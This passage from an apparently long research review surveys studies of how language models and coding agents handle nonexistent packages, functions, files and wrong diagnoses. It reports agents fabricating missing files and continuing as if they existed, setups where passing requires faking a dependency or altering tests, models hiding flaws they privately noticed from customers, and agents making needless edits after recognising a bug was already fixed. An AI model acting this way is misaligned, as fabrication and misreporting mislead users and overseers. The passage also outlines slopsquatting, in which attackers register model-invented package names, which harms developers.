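The instruction made responses longer, more than doubling the average length for GPT-4.1-mini. It may also have caused false alarms, but the study didn't test it on the original, sound problems. In the cancer study described earlier, a prompt that made models more cautious also made them challenge many sound questions. FPBench also counts a silent repair as a failure to report the fault, even if the model correctly guessed the missing condition.

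A model can find a deleted condition or a contradictory comment by reading more carefully, because these errors leave evidence in the prompt. A request for the nonexistent `serde_ultra` contains no contradiction, so an instruction to check the request can only make the model check whether it recognizes the name.

### Names from the user and names from the model

In Dasu and colleagues' benchmark, the user supplies every fictional package name. Models also invent names when a user describes a task and leaves the choice of package to them. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls names supplied by the user induced and those invented by the model natural. It reports a rate nearly twice as high for induced names as for natural ones, but cautions that the comparison is based on few attempts.

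*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in eight small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Planting fabricated package names in the prompts raised the share of nonexistent packages in the answers by up to 45 percentage points. That share was highest for Ruby, at 81% to 95%. Ruby and Rust have much smaller package registries than JavaScript, so the number of packages doesn't explain why models accept fabricated names.

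The largest study of nonexistent names that models introduce themselves is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected programming questions from Stack Overflow and had a model write others from descriptions of popular packages. They then used 16 models to generate 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the packages in it existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names in total.

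Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five newer models the same questions in April 2026 and checked the package names in their responses against the live registries that November. The table shows the share of package mentions that were fictional and the share of responses that contained at least one fictional package.

| Model | Package mentions | Responses |
|---|---|---|
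| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

These rates are close to those of the best commercial models from 2024. The gap between open and commercial models has disappeared, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by mentions but the lowest by responses, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. The study ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, so its usual behaviour may differ. The questions have also been public since January 2025, and models trained on them might do better on them than on new ones.

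Many of the volunteered names look like slightly wrong versions of real ones. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 are one edit away from the name of a registered package. Some of these similarities are probably coincidences, since PyPI alone lists about 857,000 names. Churilov suggests that models may have picked up other names from tutorials that refer to packages informally.

A model that rarely makes up a name may still accept a fictional one from the user. In Churilov's test, fewer than 5% of the packages that DeepSeek V3.2 mentioned were fictional, yet it accepted every fictional npm package and Rust crate in Dasu and colleagues' benchmark. The two figures may not describe the same model, because DeepSeek's service returned the name of a newer version during part of Churilov's run. Even so, the gap is so large that the rates for made-up names are little help in predicting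 how the closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would treat a fictional name supplied by the user. Dasu and colleagues didn't test any closed models, and newer ones might do considerably better.

Two other limits of their benchmark seem less serious. Each model gave only one response per request, so any single result could be due to chance, but the totals combine thousands of responses. The requests also come from templates, and real users may phrase theirs differently. The overall rate of 54% is specific to this mix of requests, since the setting changed the rate by 21 points. The format also doesn't let a model get an answer if it asks which package the user meant.

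### Slopsquatting

A fictional package name becomes dangerous when somebody registers it. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker asks popular models many coding questions, collects the package names they invent, and publishes malicious code under one of those names. A developer later asks a similar question, gets the same name, and runs the install command. Installing a Python or JavaScript package can run code on the developer's computer, so the attack can succeed before the developer uses the package.

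In 2023, Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, documented attacks that exploit package names invented by language models. In *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Andrew Nesbitt traces the word "slopsquatting" to a conversation with Seth Larson in April 2025. It is modelled on "typosquatting", an older attack in which somebody registers a likely misspelling of a popular package and waits for a developer to type it. Developers can avoid typosquatting by typing carefully, but that doesn't help when the model invented the name.

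Slopsquatting works only if models invent the same names repeatedly. The security company Socket reports that in Spracklen and colleagues' study, 58% of the invented names appeared more than once in ten runs of the same prompt. Names that several models invent are more useful to attackers, because registering one name can reach users of all those models. Churilov estimates that querying five models at that study's scale costs about $1,160.

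The attack takes little effort, but registrations still seem uncommon. Of the 2,282 fictional names in Churilov's study, 25 had been registered about six months later. At least one carried malware, while others may belong to researchers or to people trying to keep the names from attackers. The list of 104 names that all five models invented was accidentally public for most of that time, but only one of them was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. The comparison was too small to detect anything but a large increase in registrations.

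The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. In August 2026, Loupia reported in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* that attackers had published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours, using plausible names of the kind that models invent. This shows how quickly attackers can register names in bulk, but it doesn't establish that any model had suggested these names.

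Users can also come to believe that a name a model made up is real. A developer who gets `dotenv-vault-lite` from one model, or from a web page that a model wrote, may ask another model how to use it. Dasu and colleagues tested this kind of request, and most of their models would have supplied the instructions.

### What registry checks miss

Looking up each name in the registry before installing anything catches names that nobody has registered, including `dotenv-vault-lite` at the time of the study. But as Spracklen and colleagues point out, this defence fails once an attacker has registered the name, because the registry then lists the package like any other.

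A name can also belong to a harmless package that does something else. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) gives the example of a developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files and follows a model's advice to install `tabula`. The PyPI package with that name formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012. The developer needed `tabula-py`. One model in Dasu and colleagues' study recommended `pywfm` for reading files of electrical signals recorded by an oscilloscope, but the real `pywfm` is a machine-learning tool.

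*Names Can Hurt* reports that half of the 179 package mentions flagged by its detector used names that existed on PyPI, and it describes those packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes. This probably overstates the problem, because Python packages often have one name for installation and another for use in code. For example, a developer installs `Pillow` but writes `import PIL`. The name `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90 flags on existing packages, and five similar names, including `tabula` and `skimage`, account for another 18. If the model used those names in import statements, its code was correct. The danger is that a developer who sees `import tabula` will guess that the install command is `pip install tabula`.

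Checks can also reject valid code. Modules that come with Python, such as `json`, don't need to be in the registry, and Djire and colleagues found that counting them as fictional inflated Python hallucination rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov's first results counted some valid import names as fictional, along with real packages that were missing from an outdated list. Correcting these and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The date of the check matters too, because a name that was fictional when the model wrote it may belong to a real package by the time a researcher checks it.

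Some defences check more than whether a package exists. The detector in *Names Can Hurt* relies mostly on the package's number of maintainers and whether it links to a GitHub page. These are reasonable warning signs, but an attacker could presumably add a link and a second maintainer. Djire and colleagues gave models relevant registry entries before they answered, which lowered the rate of fictional packages in 18 of 32 combinations of model and language. When the prompt contained a planted name, both this method and asking the model to review its own answer worked better than any method that only changed how the model chose its next token.

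Another approach is to check package names as the model writes them (*PackMonitor*, 2026). This could keep nonexistent packages out of the code, but it wouldn't by itself tell the user that anything was wrong. If the software blocks `serde_ultra` and the model uses `serde` without comment, the user may believe they have the package they asked for.

A package check also misses made-up functions in real packages. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) found that six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, used nonexistent library features in 8% to 40% of their responses. Tools that examine code without running it caught 14% to 85% of these errors, depending on the tool, the model and the set of problems. After reviewing the errors by hand, the researchers estimated that even an ideal tool of this kind would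 catch at most 48.5% to 77% of them.

Dasu and colleagues found that in 18% of the hallucinations about plausible nonexistent things, the model wrote ordinary code with real packages and put the fictional name only in a comment, a function name or the explanation. Such code can run without errors and pass every registry check, so the user would have to read it closely to discover that it doesn't use what they asked for.

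## What coding agents do when they can check the repository

A coding agent can check whether a name exists by searching the repository for it. The agent works through a harness, the program that connects the model to a computer and determines which tools the model can use. Typical tools let the model list the files in a folder, search their text, open and edit them, and run commands.

### From a wrong name to an edit

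Suppose a user writes, "In `src/settings.py`, make `load_settings` return an empty dictionary if the file is missing." The repository has no `src/settings.py`, and the user means `parse_config` in `src/config.py`. An agent might proceed as follows.

1. It tries to open `src/settings.py`, and the tool returns "File not found".
2. It lists the `src` folder and sees `config.py`, `strings.py` and `main.py`.
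3. It searches the repository for `load_settings` and gets no matches.
4. It tries broader terms such as "load" and "settings", which lead to `load_strings` in `strings.py` and a comment about user settings in `config.py`.
5. It reads the functions in both files and learns that `parse_config` reads the configuration file.
6. It edits `parse_config`, creates `src/settings.py` with a new `load_settings` in it, or tells the user that it can't find the function.

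If the user had typed `parse_confg`, searching for the first few letters would probably have been enough. If the user had asked for `load_profile`, the agent would have found nothing suitable, which after a thorough search is good evidence that the function doesn't exist. A model without tools never gets this evidence, which may be one reason such models so often accept fictional packages.

How the search goes depends on the agent's tools. *SWE-Compass* (2025) documents a typical set. Its `find_file` tool looks for files with a given name, so a wrong name returns nothing and the agent has to think of another. Its `search_file` tool searches only the open file unless the agent specifies a different one, so an empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong file. Its `create_file` tool creates a file with whatever name the agent supplies.

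The editing tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) requires the exact text that the agent wants to replace, so an attempt to edit a missing function fails. But an agent given the wrong function name may get no error if it creates a new function instead. The project's tests may not reveal the mistake either, because no existing code calls the new function.

The same harness includes instructions for common errors. After a "File not found" error, the agent should assume the path is incorrect and list or search for the correct one before it tries again. If it still fails, it should ask the user. This is good advice when a correct path exists, as with a typo or a misremembered path. If the user named a file that nobody wrote, it could lead the agent to settle for the nearest substitute.

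Some agents see a call fail and then repeat it instead of trying another search. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why this happens in agents built on small models. Its remedies include a short note that gives the type of error, such as "no such file", and states that the agent can't repeat the call.

An agent can also check the repository and then ask the user. In an example from *SWE-Journey* (2026), a user noticed that some uploaded files had an extra prefix in their names and asked the agent to remove it. Claude Opus 5 inspected the code, explained two ways to make the names match, and asked which one the user wanted. The user replied that they'd had it backwards and that every file should have the prefix. GPT-5.6 Sol changed the code without asking.

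### Wrong names in agents' own reasoning

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents get names and other facts wrong as they work. They ran four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks in real repositories. This produced 400 trajectories, or step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did.

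A language model extracted 76,537 checkable claims, such as statements about what a function returns, from the agents' written reasoning. An automated checker compared each claim with the task, the original repository and the documentation for any libraries, and judged 11.2% of them false. The researchers reviewed 896 of the claims judged false and agreed with the checker on 86.3% of them, which lowers the estimate to 9.6%. They didn't look for false claims that the checker had missed, so the true rate may be higher.

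Of the false claims that the researchers confirmed, 11.3% referred to something that doesn't exist or isn't what the agent meant. For example, one agent wrote that a library for the Redis database has a setting called `MaxConnIdleTime`, but the setting is actually called `ConnMaxIdleTime`. More than half of the false claims misdescribed something real, and the rest were too broad or left something out. By these figures, wrong names account for about 1% of all checkable claims, or roughly two per trajectory.

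Wang and colleagues say that agents working in a repository mostly get identifiers right because they can look them up. In one trajectory, DeepSeek-V3.2 guessed that a function called `getCapabilities` would check a server's policy, then read the existing tests and found the method written for that purpose. But the study didn't include agents without repository access, so it can't show how much the access helped. The models may also have learned some names in training, since the projects are public.

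The tasks contained no planted wrong names. The results show that agents seldom introduce a wrong name themselves, but this is little evidence of how they would treat one from the user. How often a model introduces wrong names can be very different from how often it accepts a user's, as it was for DeepSeek V3.2 with fictional packages.

When the researchers identified a false claim behind a defect and told the agent the truth, the agent fixed that defect in 89% of cases. In one exception, Qwen3.6 had called a method `to_dict()` that doesn't exist. The researchers told it that the real method was `dict()`, but it then wrote `dict(obj)`, which is a different operation and also wrong.

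Models also make mistakes when answering questions about real, correctly named code. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammad, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) turned reviewers' comments from 13 open source projects into 15 questions, such as whether it matters which of two ways a function uses to look up a value. Twenty models answered each question three times, apparently without tools to search the project, and three researchers graded the answers by hand.

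On average, the models' answers contained false information for 58.3% of the questions. They scored 63.7% on questions about how a library behaves and 55.0% on questions about the project's own code, where general knowledge is less useful. No model gave a completely correct answer to more than two questions in all three attempts. The 58.3% is a share of questions and the 9.6% from Wang and colleagues is a share of single claims, so the difference between them doesn't measure the benefit of searching. The comparison between question types is also rough because there were only 15 questions.

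Coding agents may not check an assumption even when they can. *Failure as a Process* (2026) identifies false premises as the most common cause of decisive errors by command-line coding agents, accounting for 30.7% of them. These premises were assumptions about the task or the computer that the agent acted on without verifying.

### Plausible but wrong diagnoses

Bug reports often include a guess about the cause. A wrong guess can be harder to detect than a wrong name because it usually refers to real code. The agent finds the function the user blamed and gets no error message suggesting that the problem is elsewhere.

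*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in Python projects that people have checked for clarity. The researchers chose bugs that at least three of five models had already solved, then had a language model add a professional-sounding but incorrect explanation to each report. An agent worked on each altered report until it had gathered the relevant information and was ready to act. The researchers stopped it there and gave the record of its work to each model tested, which had to supply the next step.

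Another language model graded the responses. An agent got the lowest grade if it accepted the wrong diagnosis and acted on it, the middle grade if it expressed some doubt or kept exploring without rejecting the diagnosis, and the highest if it challenged the diagnosis, set out to test it or found the right approach independently.

The published results give the average score and the share of responses that received the lowest grade. The other two columns in this table follow from those figures if the three grades count as 0, ½ and 1.

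| Model | Accepted the diagnosis | Unsure or partly influenced | Resisted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 38% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% | 23% | 28% |

In one case, the added explanation was that a web framework didn't handle a certain type of data. The agent had already seen code that handled it, but still repeated the explanation and added a redundant fix.

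The middle grade can go to a sensible first step, such as one response's search for the function that the user had blamed. The grader agreed with human graders on only about 76% of a sample of 160 responses covering all the benchmark's settings. A more basic limitation is that each model took only one step. An agent that makes a bad edit can still run the tests, see them fail and revise the edit.

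In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) let newer agents work through the whole task. They added a confident suggestion that pointed to the wrong file, change or cause, but kept the problem description, so the task was still solvable. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without and with the wrong suggestion.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 → 75.5 | 71.0 → 59.5 |
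| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 57.5 → 48.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 → 71.4 | 61.5 → 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 → 70.8 | 53.8 → 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 → 68.8 | 53.8 → 37.2 |

The wrong suggestion lowered the score in nine of the ten comparisons, but the agents still solved most of the tasks they could solve without it, evidently because running tests helped. Even agents instructed always to follow the misleading suggestion solved between 50% and 61% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The main results don't separate the three kinds of suggestion, so they can't show whether naming the wrong file does less harm than naming the wrong cause.

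A general warning about misleading suggestions hardly helped the Gemini models on SWE-bench Verified. A warning that identified the misleading suggestion restored almost all of the lost performance for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, but little of it for 3.7 Flash. Part of that model's loss may have come from missing a useful hint, because the wrong suggestion replaced any diagnosis in the original report in this benchmark.

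Agents that followed bad advice usually did so without examining it. Sometimes they expressed doubt but complied anyway, which resembles the hedged compliance that Dasu and colleagues found. These cases made up 19% of the times Claude Opus 4.8 complied and 2% of the times GPT-5.5 did.

Agents can also recognise a problem without mentioning it. In a separate customer-service simulation, Wu and colleagues compared the Gemini models' private reasoning with their messages to the customer. When a model had privately identified the flaw, it failed to tell the customer in 23% to 34% of cases.

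### Bugs that someone has already fixed

A request to fix a bug makes sense only if the bug is still there, which an agent can check by running the code. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) tests whether agents do this. Its benchmark, FixedBench, consists of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in which the correct fix is already in place. The right response is to leave the program alone, although the agent may add tests or comments.

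The agents had a working environment and a record of past changes, the most recent of which was the fix. Even so, the five models made unnecessary changes to the program in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers also varied the instructions for two of the models, and this table shows how often those two made unnecessary changes.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 35.0% | 39.5% |
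| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug didn't help unless the instruction also allowed it to stop. The trajectories of Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest why. With the third instruction, it recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs but left the program unchanged in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of runs it recognised this and changed the program anyway. With the fourth instruction, it recognised the fix about as often (81.0%), and when it did, it nearly always left the program unchanged.

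These figures come from a language model that classified the agent's actions and sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. Still, how the agent handled an error depended on its task, as in Chen and colleagues' study of false statements.

Agents that correctly left the code alone had looked at the record of past changes about twice as often as those that edited it (64% against 31%). They were also more likely to have tried to reproduce the bug before editing (49% against 30%). More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini avoided unnecessary edits in 61.5% of runs at the lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at the highest, a difference within the margin of error.

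The instruction that worked best also made agents more likely to leave faulty code unchanged. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested 150 tasks in which a weaker model had made a faulty attempt at the fix, so the program still needed work. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the program unchanged in 71% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. With permission to stop, the figures rose to 81% and 94%. Perhaps the models mistook the faulty attempt for a working fix. A similar problem could arise when a user names a function that does something close to what they want, because an agent that stops at the first plausible match may never find the right one.

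### Files that are missing altogether

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, tested something closer to a nonexistent reference. They built tasks with eight parts, each depending on an arbitrary value stored in its own file. They then removed the values by deleting the files or replacing their contents with filler. The agent could not work out what the values had been, so the best response was to say so.

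When all eight values were missing, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight trials, Claude Fable in six, Claude Sonnet in two and Claude Haiku in one. GPT-5 never reported this in its eight trials, and neither did GLM-5.2 in its six. When agents continued anyway, they guessed the values or left placeholders, and Haiku created the missing files in three trials. In one trial, an agent made up all eight files and continued as though they had always been there.

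Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that how often an agent reports a missing fact depends on the model. The differences among the four Claude models support this, since all four used the same harness. GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 each used a different one, so the harness may account for some of their failures to report it. There were also few trials, although another 96 with Haiku gave nearly the same rate as the first eight.

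*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) uses a similar design for software packages. Its repositories require a package that the agent lacks the credentials to download. The tests can pass only if the agent writes a fake replacement or alters the tests, so the correct response is to report that it couldn't complete the setup.

In both designs, the missing item belongs to the project and has no substitute. The user hasn't misnamed anything, so the agent can't fix the problem by correcting a name. Another test by Mohammadi and colleagues renamed parts of a well-known Python library and recorded whether models used the new name, went back to the old one, mixed the two or invented a third. With five names changed, the models handled 30% of them correctly. With ten changed, they handled 18% correctly and mixed old and new names 35% of the time. A name that a model learned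 in training can therefore override the one it is given. That would help a user who misremembers the name of a famous function, but not a user whose project has deliberately renamed it.

Agents may also trust a project's documents more than its code. In all 39 trials of another test, they followed a written standard when working code contradicted it, even when the standard required worse code. The test covered coding conventions, but a guide that still uses a function's old name might mislead an agent in the same way.

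### A direct test of misnamed files and functions

No published experiment seems to have changed a file or function name in a user's request to a coding agent and measured how the agent responded. Existing studies test wrong diagnoses, outdated bug reports and missing files, so they don't show how often agents correct a wrong name, create the missing file or function, answer as though it existed, or ask what the user meant.

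Researchers could adapt existing benchmark tasks for this purpose. Wu and colleagues already change only the request and leave the repository and the grading as they were, which makes it easier to attribute a lower score to the new wording. In their study, however, the correct description stayed in the prompt next to the wrong suggestion. To test a misnamed function, the wrong name would have to replace the right one throughout the request. Each task could then appear in several versions:

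| Name in the request | What the repository contains | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| `parse_config` | That function | Edit it |
| `parse_confg` | `parse_config` | Edit `parse_config` |
| `load_settings` | `parse_config` | Edit `parse_config` and mention the name |
| `load_settings` | `parse_config` and the unrelated `load_strings` | Edit `parse_config` and mention the name |
| `load_profile` | Nothing that loads profiles | Say so, or ask |

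The mistaken terms should be ones people would use. Researchers could collect them by asking developers to name functions, as Feitelson and colleagues did. The repositories should be new or private, so a model can't recall the right name from training. The set should also include requests from users who do want a new function, because an agent that treats every unfamiliar name as a mistake would handle those requests wrongly.

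As with wrong-word questions, the scoring should record separately whether the agent repairs the mistake and whether it flags it. Including a simulated user who can answer questions would let a request for clarification count as a success. Repeated runs would show how much the results vary by chance.

Comparing the second and third rows would be the most informative. If agents repaired `load_settings` as reliably as `parse_confg`, searching and reading the code would have made up for the lack of a spelling clue. If they did well on the third row but often edited `load_strings` on the fourth, they would probably be choosing functions by how the names look instead of what the functions do.

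## Experiments on whether coding agents ask

A coding agent that has searched the repository may still be unsure which function the user meant, and can either act on its best guess or ask. Researchers test which it does by giving agents vague or incomplete requests and a simulated user, usually another language model that has the full request. None of these experiments put a wrong file or function name in the request. Most removed details, and an agent could notice that they were missing. A request with a wrong name can look complete, although a failed search may alert the agent, so agents could ask about misnamed functions more or less often than these results suggest.

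### When a question is worth asking

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, *W* the cost of acting on a wrong guess and *Q* the cost of a question, both in minutes of the user's time. Acting at once costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average, and asking costs *Q* if the answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − *p*) × *W* > *Q*

This is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected result of acting after the answer, minus the expected result of acting now. The agent asks whichever question has the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and acts once no question's value exceeds its penalty. If every possible answer would lead to the same action, the question has no value, however uncertain the agent is.

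In the earlier noisy-channel example, `parse_confg` meant `parse_config` with a probability of about 0.996. Suppose a wrong edit takes 30 minutes to find and undo, and asking a question takes 2 minutes. Editing without asking then wastes about 8 seconds on average, so the agent should edit `parse_config` and mention the correction. But suppose the user wants the function deleted, nobody has a backup, and rewriting the wrongly deleted function would take 50 hours. Deleting without asking would then waste about 13 minutes on average, so the agent should ask, even though the probability that it has the right name is unchanged.

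| Name in the request | Chance that the best guess is wrong | Expected loss from an edit | Expected loss from a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parse_confg` | 0.4% | 0.13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| `load_settings` | 1% | 0.3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| `load_profile` | Nearly 100% | 30 minutes | 3,000 minutes |

The 1% for `load_settings` comes from the earlier word-choice example and depends on the agent having read the candidate functions. For `load_profile`, every existing function is a wrong guess, so asking is worthwhile even before a small edit.

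The rule assumes that the user is available and answers correctly, and that the agent's estimate of *p* is accurate, which is harder to guarantee. An agent that went by spelling alone would choose the wrong function for `load_settings` and be almost certain of it, so under this rule it would edit that function without asking. Dong and colleagues compared two models' stated probabilities with how often the models were right. The probabilities were fairly accurate in an animal-guessing game, but less so in diagnosing diseases.

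Their method still did at least as well as the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. It asked more questions when a correct answer was worth ten times as much. It did worse in a guessing game when the penalty for each question was high, and at the highest penalty the model would have done better to ask nothing.

### Bug reports with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each report, with instructions to keep its technical terms but cut the detail. The agents therefore still had correct names to search for, but lacked details like error messages and code samples. Vague reports from real users tend to include more of these, so the shortened reports were probably harder to work from than most real ones.

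The agents ran in OpenHands, an open source harness, and GPT-4o played the user. The simulated user had the full report and a list of the files to change, and it told the agent when it did not have a piece of information.

The researchers tested whether agents notice missing detail by giving them either the full or the shortened report. They also varied the instructions, from the mildest, which let agents ask if anything was unclear, to the strongest, which described asking as critical to success. In this table, a missed question means the agent had the shortened report and didn't ask, and a needless question means it had the full report and asked anyway.

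| Model | Missed, mild instruction | Needless, mild instruction | Missed, strong instruction | Needless, strong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

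Only Claude Sonnet 4 both missed fewer necessary questions and asked fewer needless ones with the stronger instruction. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama also missed fewer necessary questions but asked many more needless ones. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when told that asking was critical, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. The researchers counted only questions in the agent's first three turns, so an agent that read the code at length before asking would count as never having asked.

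In a separate experiment, the instructions required agents to ask. All six models solved significantly more tasks, up to 74% more, with the answers than with the shortened report alone. With the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with full reports, and Llama reached 54%. Claude Sonnet 4 took more steps when it could ask, averaging 75 compared with 65 when it couldn't.

The two Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly on how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked six and DeepSeek-V2 between four and five. Both tended to ask before exploring the code, which already contained some of the answers. DeepSeek-V2 also asked about technical details that a user was unlikely to know. Llama asked the fewest questions, but many of them, such as whether any workarounds existed, were too general to produce a useful answer.

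Some agents asked which file to change, which was the closest they came to asking about a name. Llama and DeepSeek-V2 did so in about 30% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 in 12%, although an agent can often find the file by searching. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13% of the tasks in which it learned the file's location and 5% of the others, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67% and 61%. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it had the location, and it sometimes searched for the file again after the user had named it. The agents chose when to ask, so these results may partly reflect differences between the tasks.

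### Vague terms and missing conditions

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) comes closer to testing wrong words. It used GPT-4o to rewrite 750 programming exercises in three ways. To create a missing premise, GPT-4o removed a condition, for example by asking for any palindrome made from a given string instead of the shortest one that starts with it. To create ambiguous terminology, it replaced an exact term with a vague one, so "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" became "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'". The third kind of rewrite removed the goal.

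"Organize" is vague but not mistaken, because sorting a list is one way to organize it. The vagueness is a reason to ask what the user means. A user who writes "filter the list" but wants it sorted has used a mistaken term in a request that looks precise, and ClarEval was not designed to test that case.

GPT-4o solved 89% of exercises when it had the missing information and 9% when it had to guess. When guessing, it solved 6.7% of exercises with vague terms, 9.8% with missing goals and 10.4% with missing premises, and Li and colleagues conclude that vague terms are the hardest. But these percentages match 11, 16 and 17 solutions out of 164, the number of problems in HumanEval, so the conclusion appears to rest on a difference of five or six problems.

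The results on asking don't support it either. The researchers told eleven models and agents to ask when a request was unclear, and a scripted user answered their questions. Four of the eleven recovered their smallest share of the missing information when the terms were vague, but five recovered their largest. The breakdown of first replies by type doesn't help, because the paper prints identical numbers for two different measures.

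Over whole conversations, GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing information and CodeLlama 70B recovered 39%. When told to "organize" a list, GPT5-Coder asked whether that meant sorting and in which order, while CodeLlama sorted it in ascending order without asking. GPT5-Coder also tended to combine several questions in one message, so it averaged 1.5 turns per piece of information, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Every request in ClarEval is unclear, so the scores don't measure how often these models would ask questions about a clear one.

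### Programming problems with information deleted

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 recent programming problems taken from LiveCodeBench. They label many of the gaps "terminology" because the text no longer explains a term or symbol, such as the marks on a grid, not because it uses the wrong one.

At each step, the model could either ask one question or write the program. This table shows the average number of questions per problem and the percentage of problems solved.

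| Model | Questions asked | Solved with gaps | Solved when complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |

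The average problem needed 1.65 questions. Only Gemini asked more than that, and many of its questions weren't about the gap. When a problem had two gaps, even the best model asked about both only 8% of the time. Models that asked more questions didn't necessarily solve more problems. GPT-5 solved the most problems with gaps while asking fewer than half the questions needed, perhaps because it guessed well or had seen the original problems, which are public.

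The researchers ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5 both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it scored slightly higher on complete problems, but it asked slightly fewer questions and solved fewer of the problems with gaps. One model is thin evidence, but Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found a similar pattern with ambiguous factual questions. GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification when its reasoning effort was above the low setting. They suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose an answer, not to consider whether to ask.

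Some of the deleted information wasn't needed. One problem describes a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each adding or removing one card. The researchers deleted the statement that the stack would never run out, but a reader can work that out from the numbers. The model failed because it overlooked the 100 cards, which the problem still mentioned, and started with an empty stack.

The same research group later tested newer models on this benchmark in *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). When the prompt simply told the models to ask or write code, GPT-5.5 asked about 15% of the gaps, Grok 4.5 about 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 32%. To improve on this, the researchers had the model list possible questions and two plausible answers to each. The model then wrote three programs for each answer, ran all six on the same inputs, and kept the question only if the two answers led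 to different results.

With this method, the share of gaps that GPT-5.5 asked about rose from 15% to 37%, but the share of problems it solved rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. It was probably already guessing many of the missing details correctly.

### What passing the tests leaves open

Hidden tests in benchmarks like these check for the behaviour the user wanted, so an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks. Tests are even less informative when nobody has decided what the right behaviour is.

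A small experiment used a program with a returns queue, a warehouse queue and one shared function that handles priorities for both. The user wanted an "expedite" priority. In 18 runs, the request and the project's policy stated whether the new priority applied to returns only or to both queues, and the agent made the change in the right place every time.

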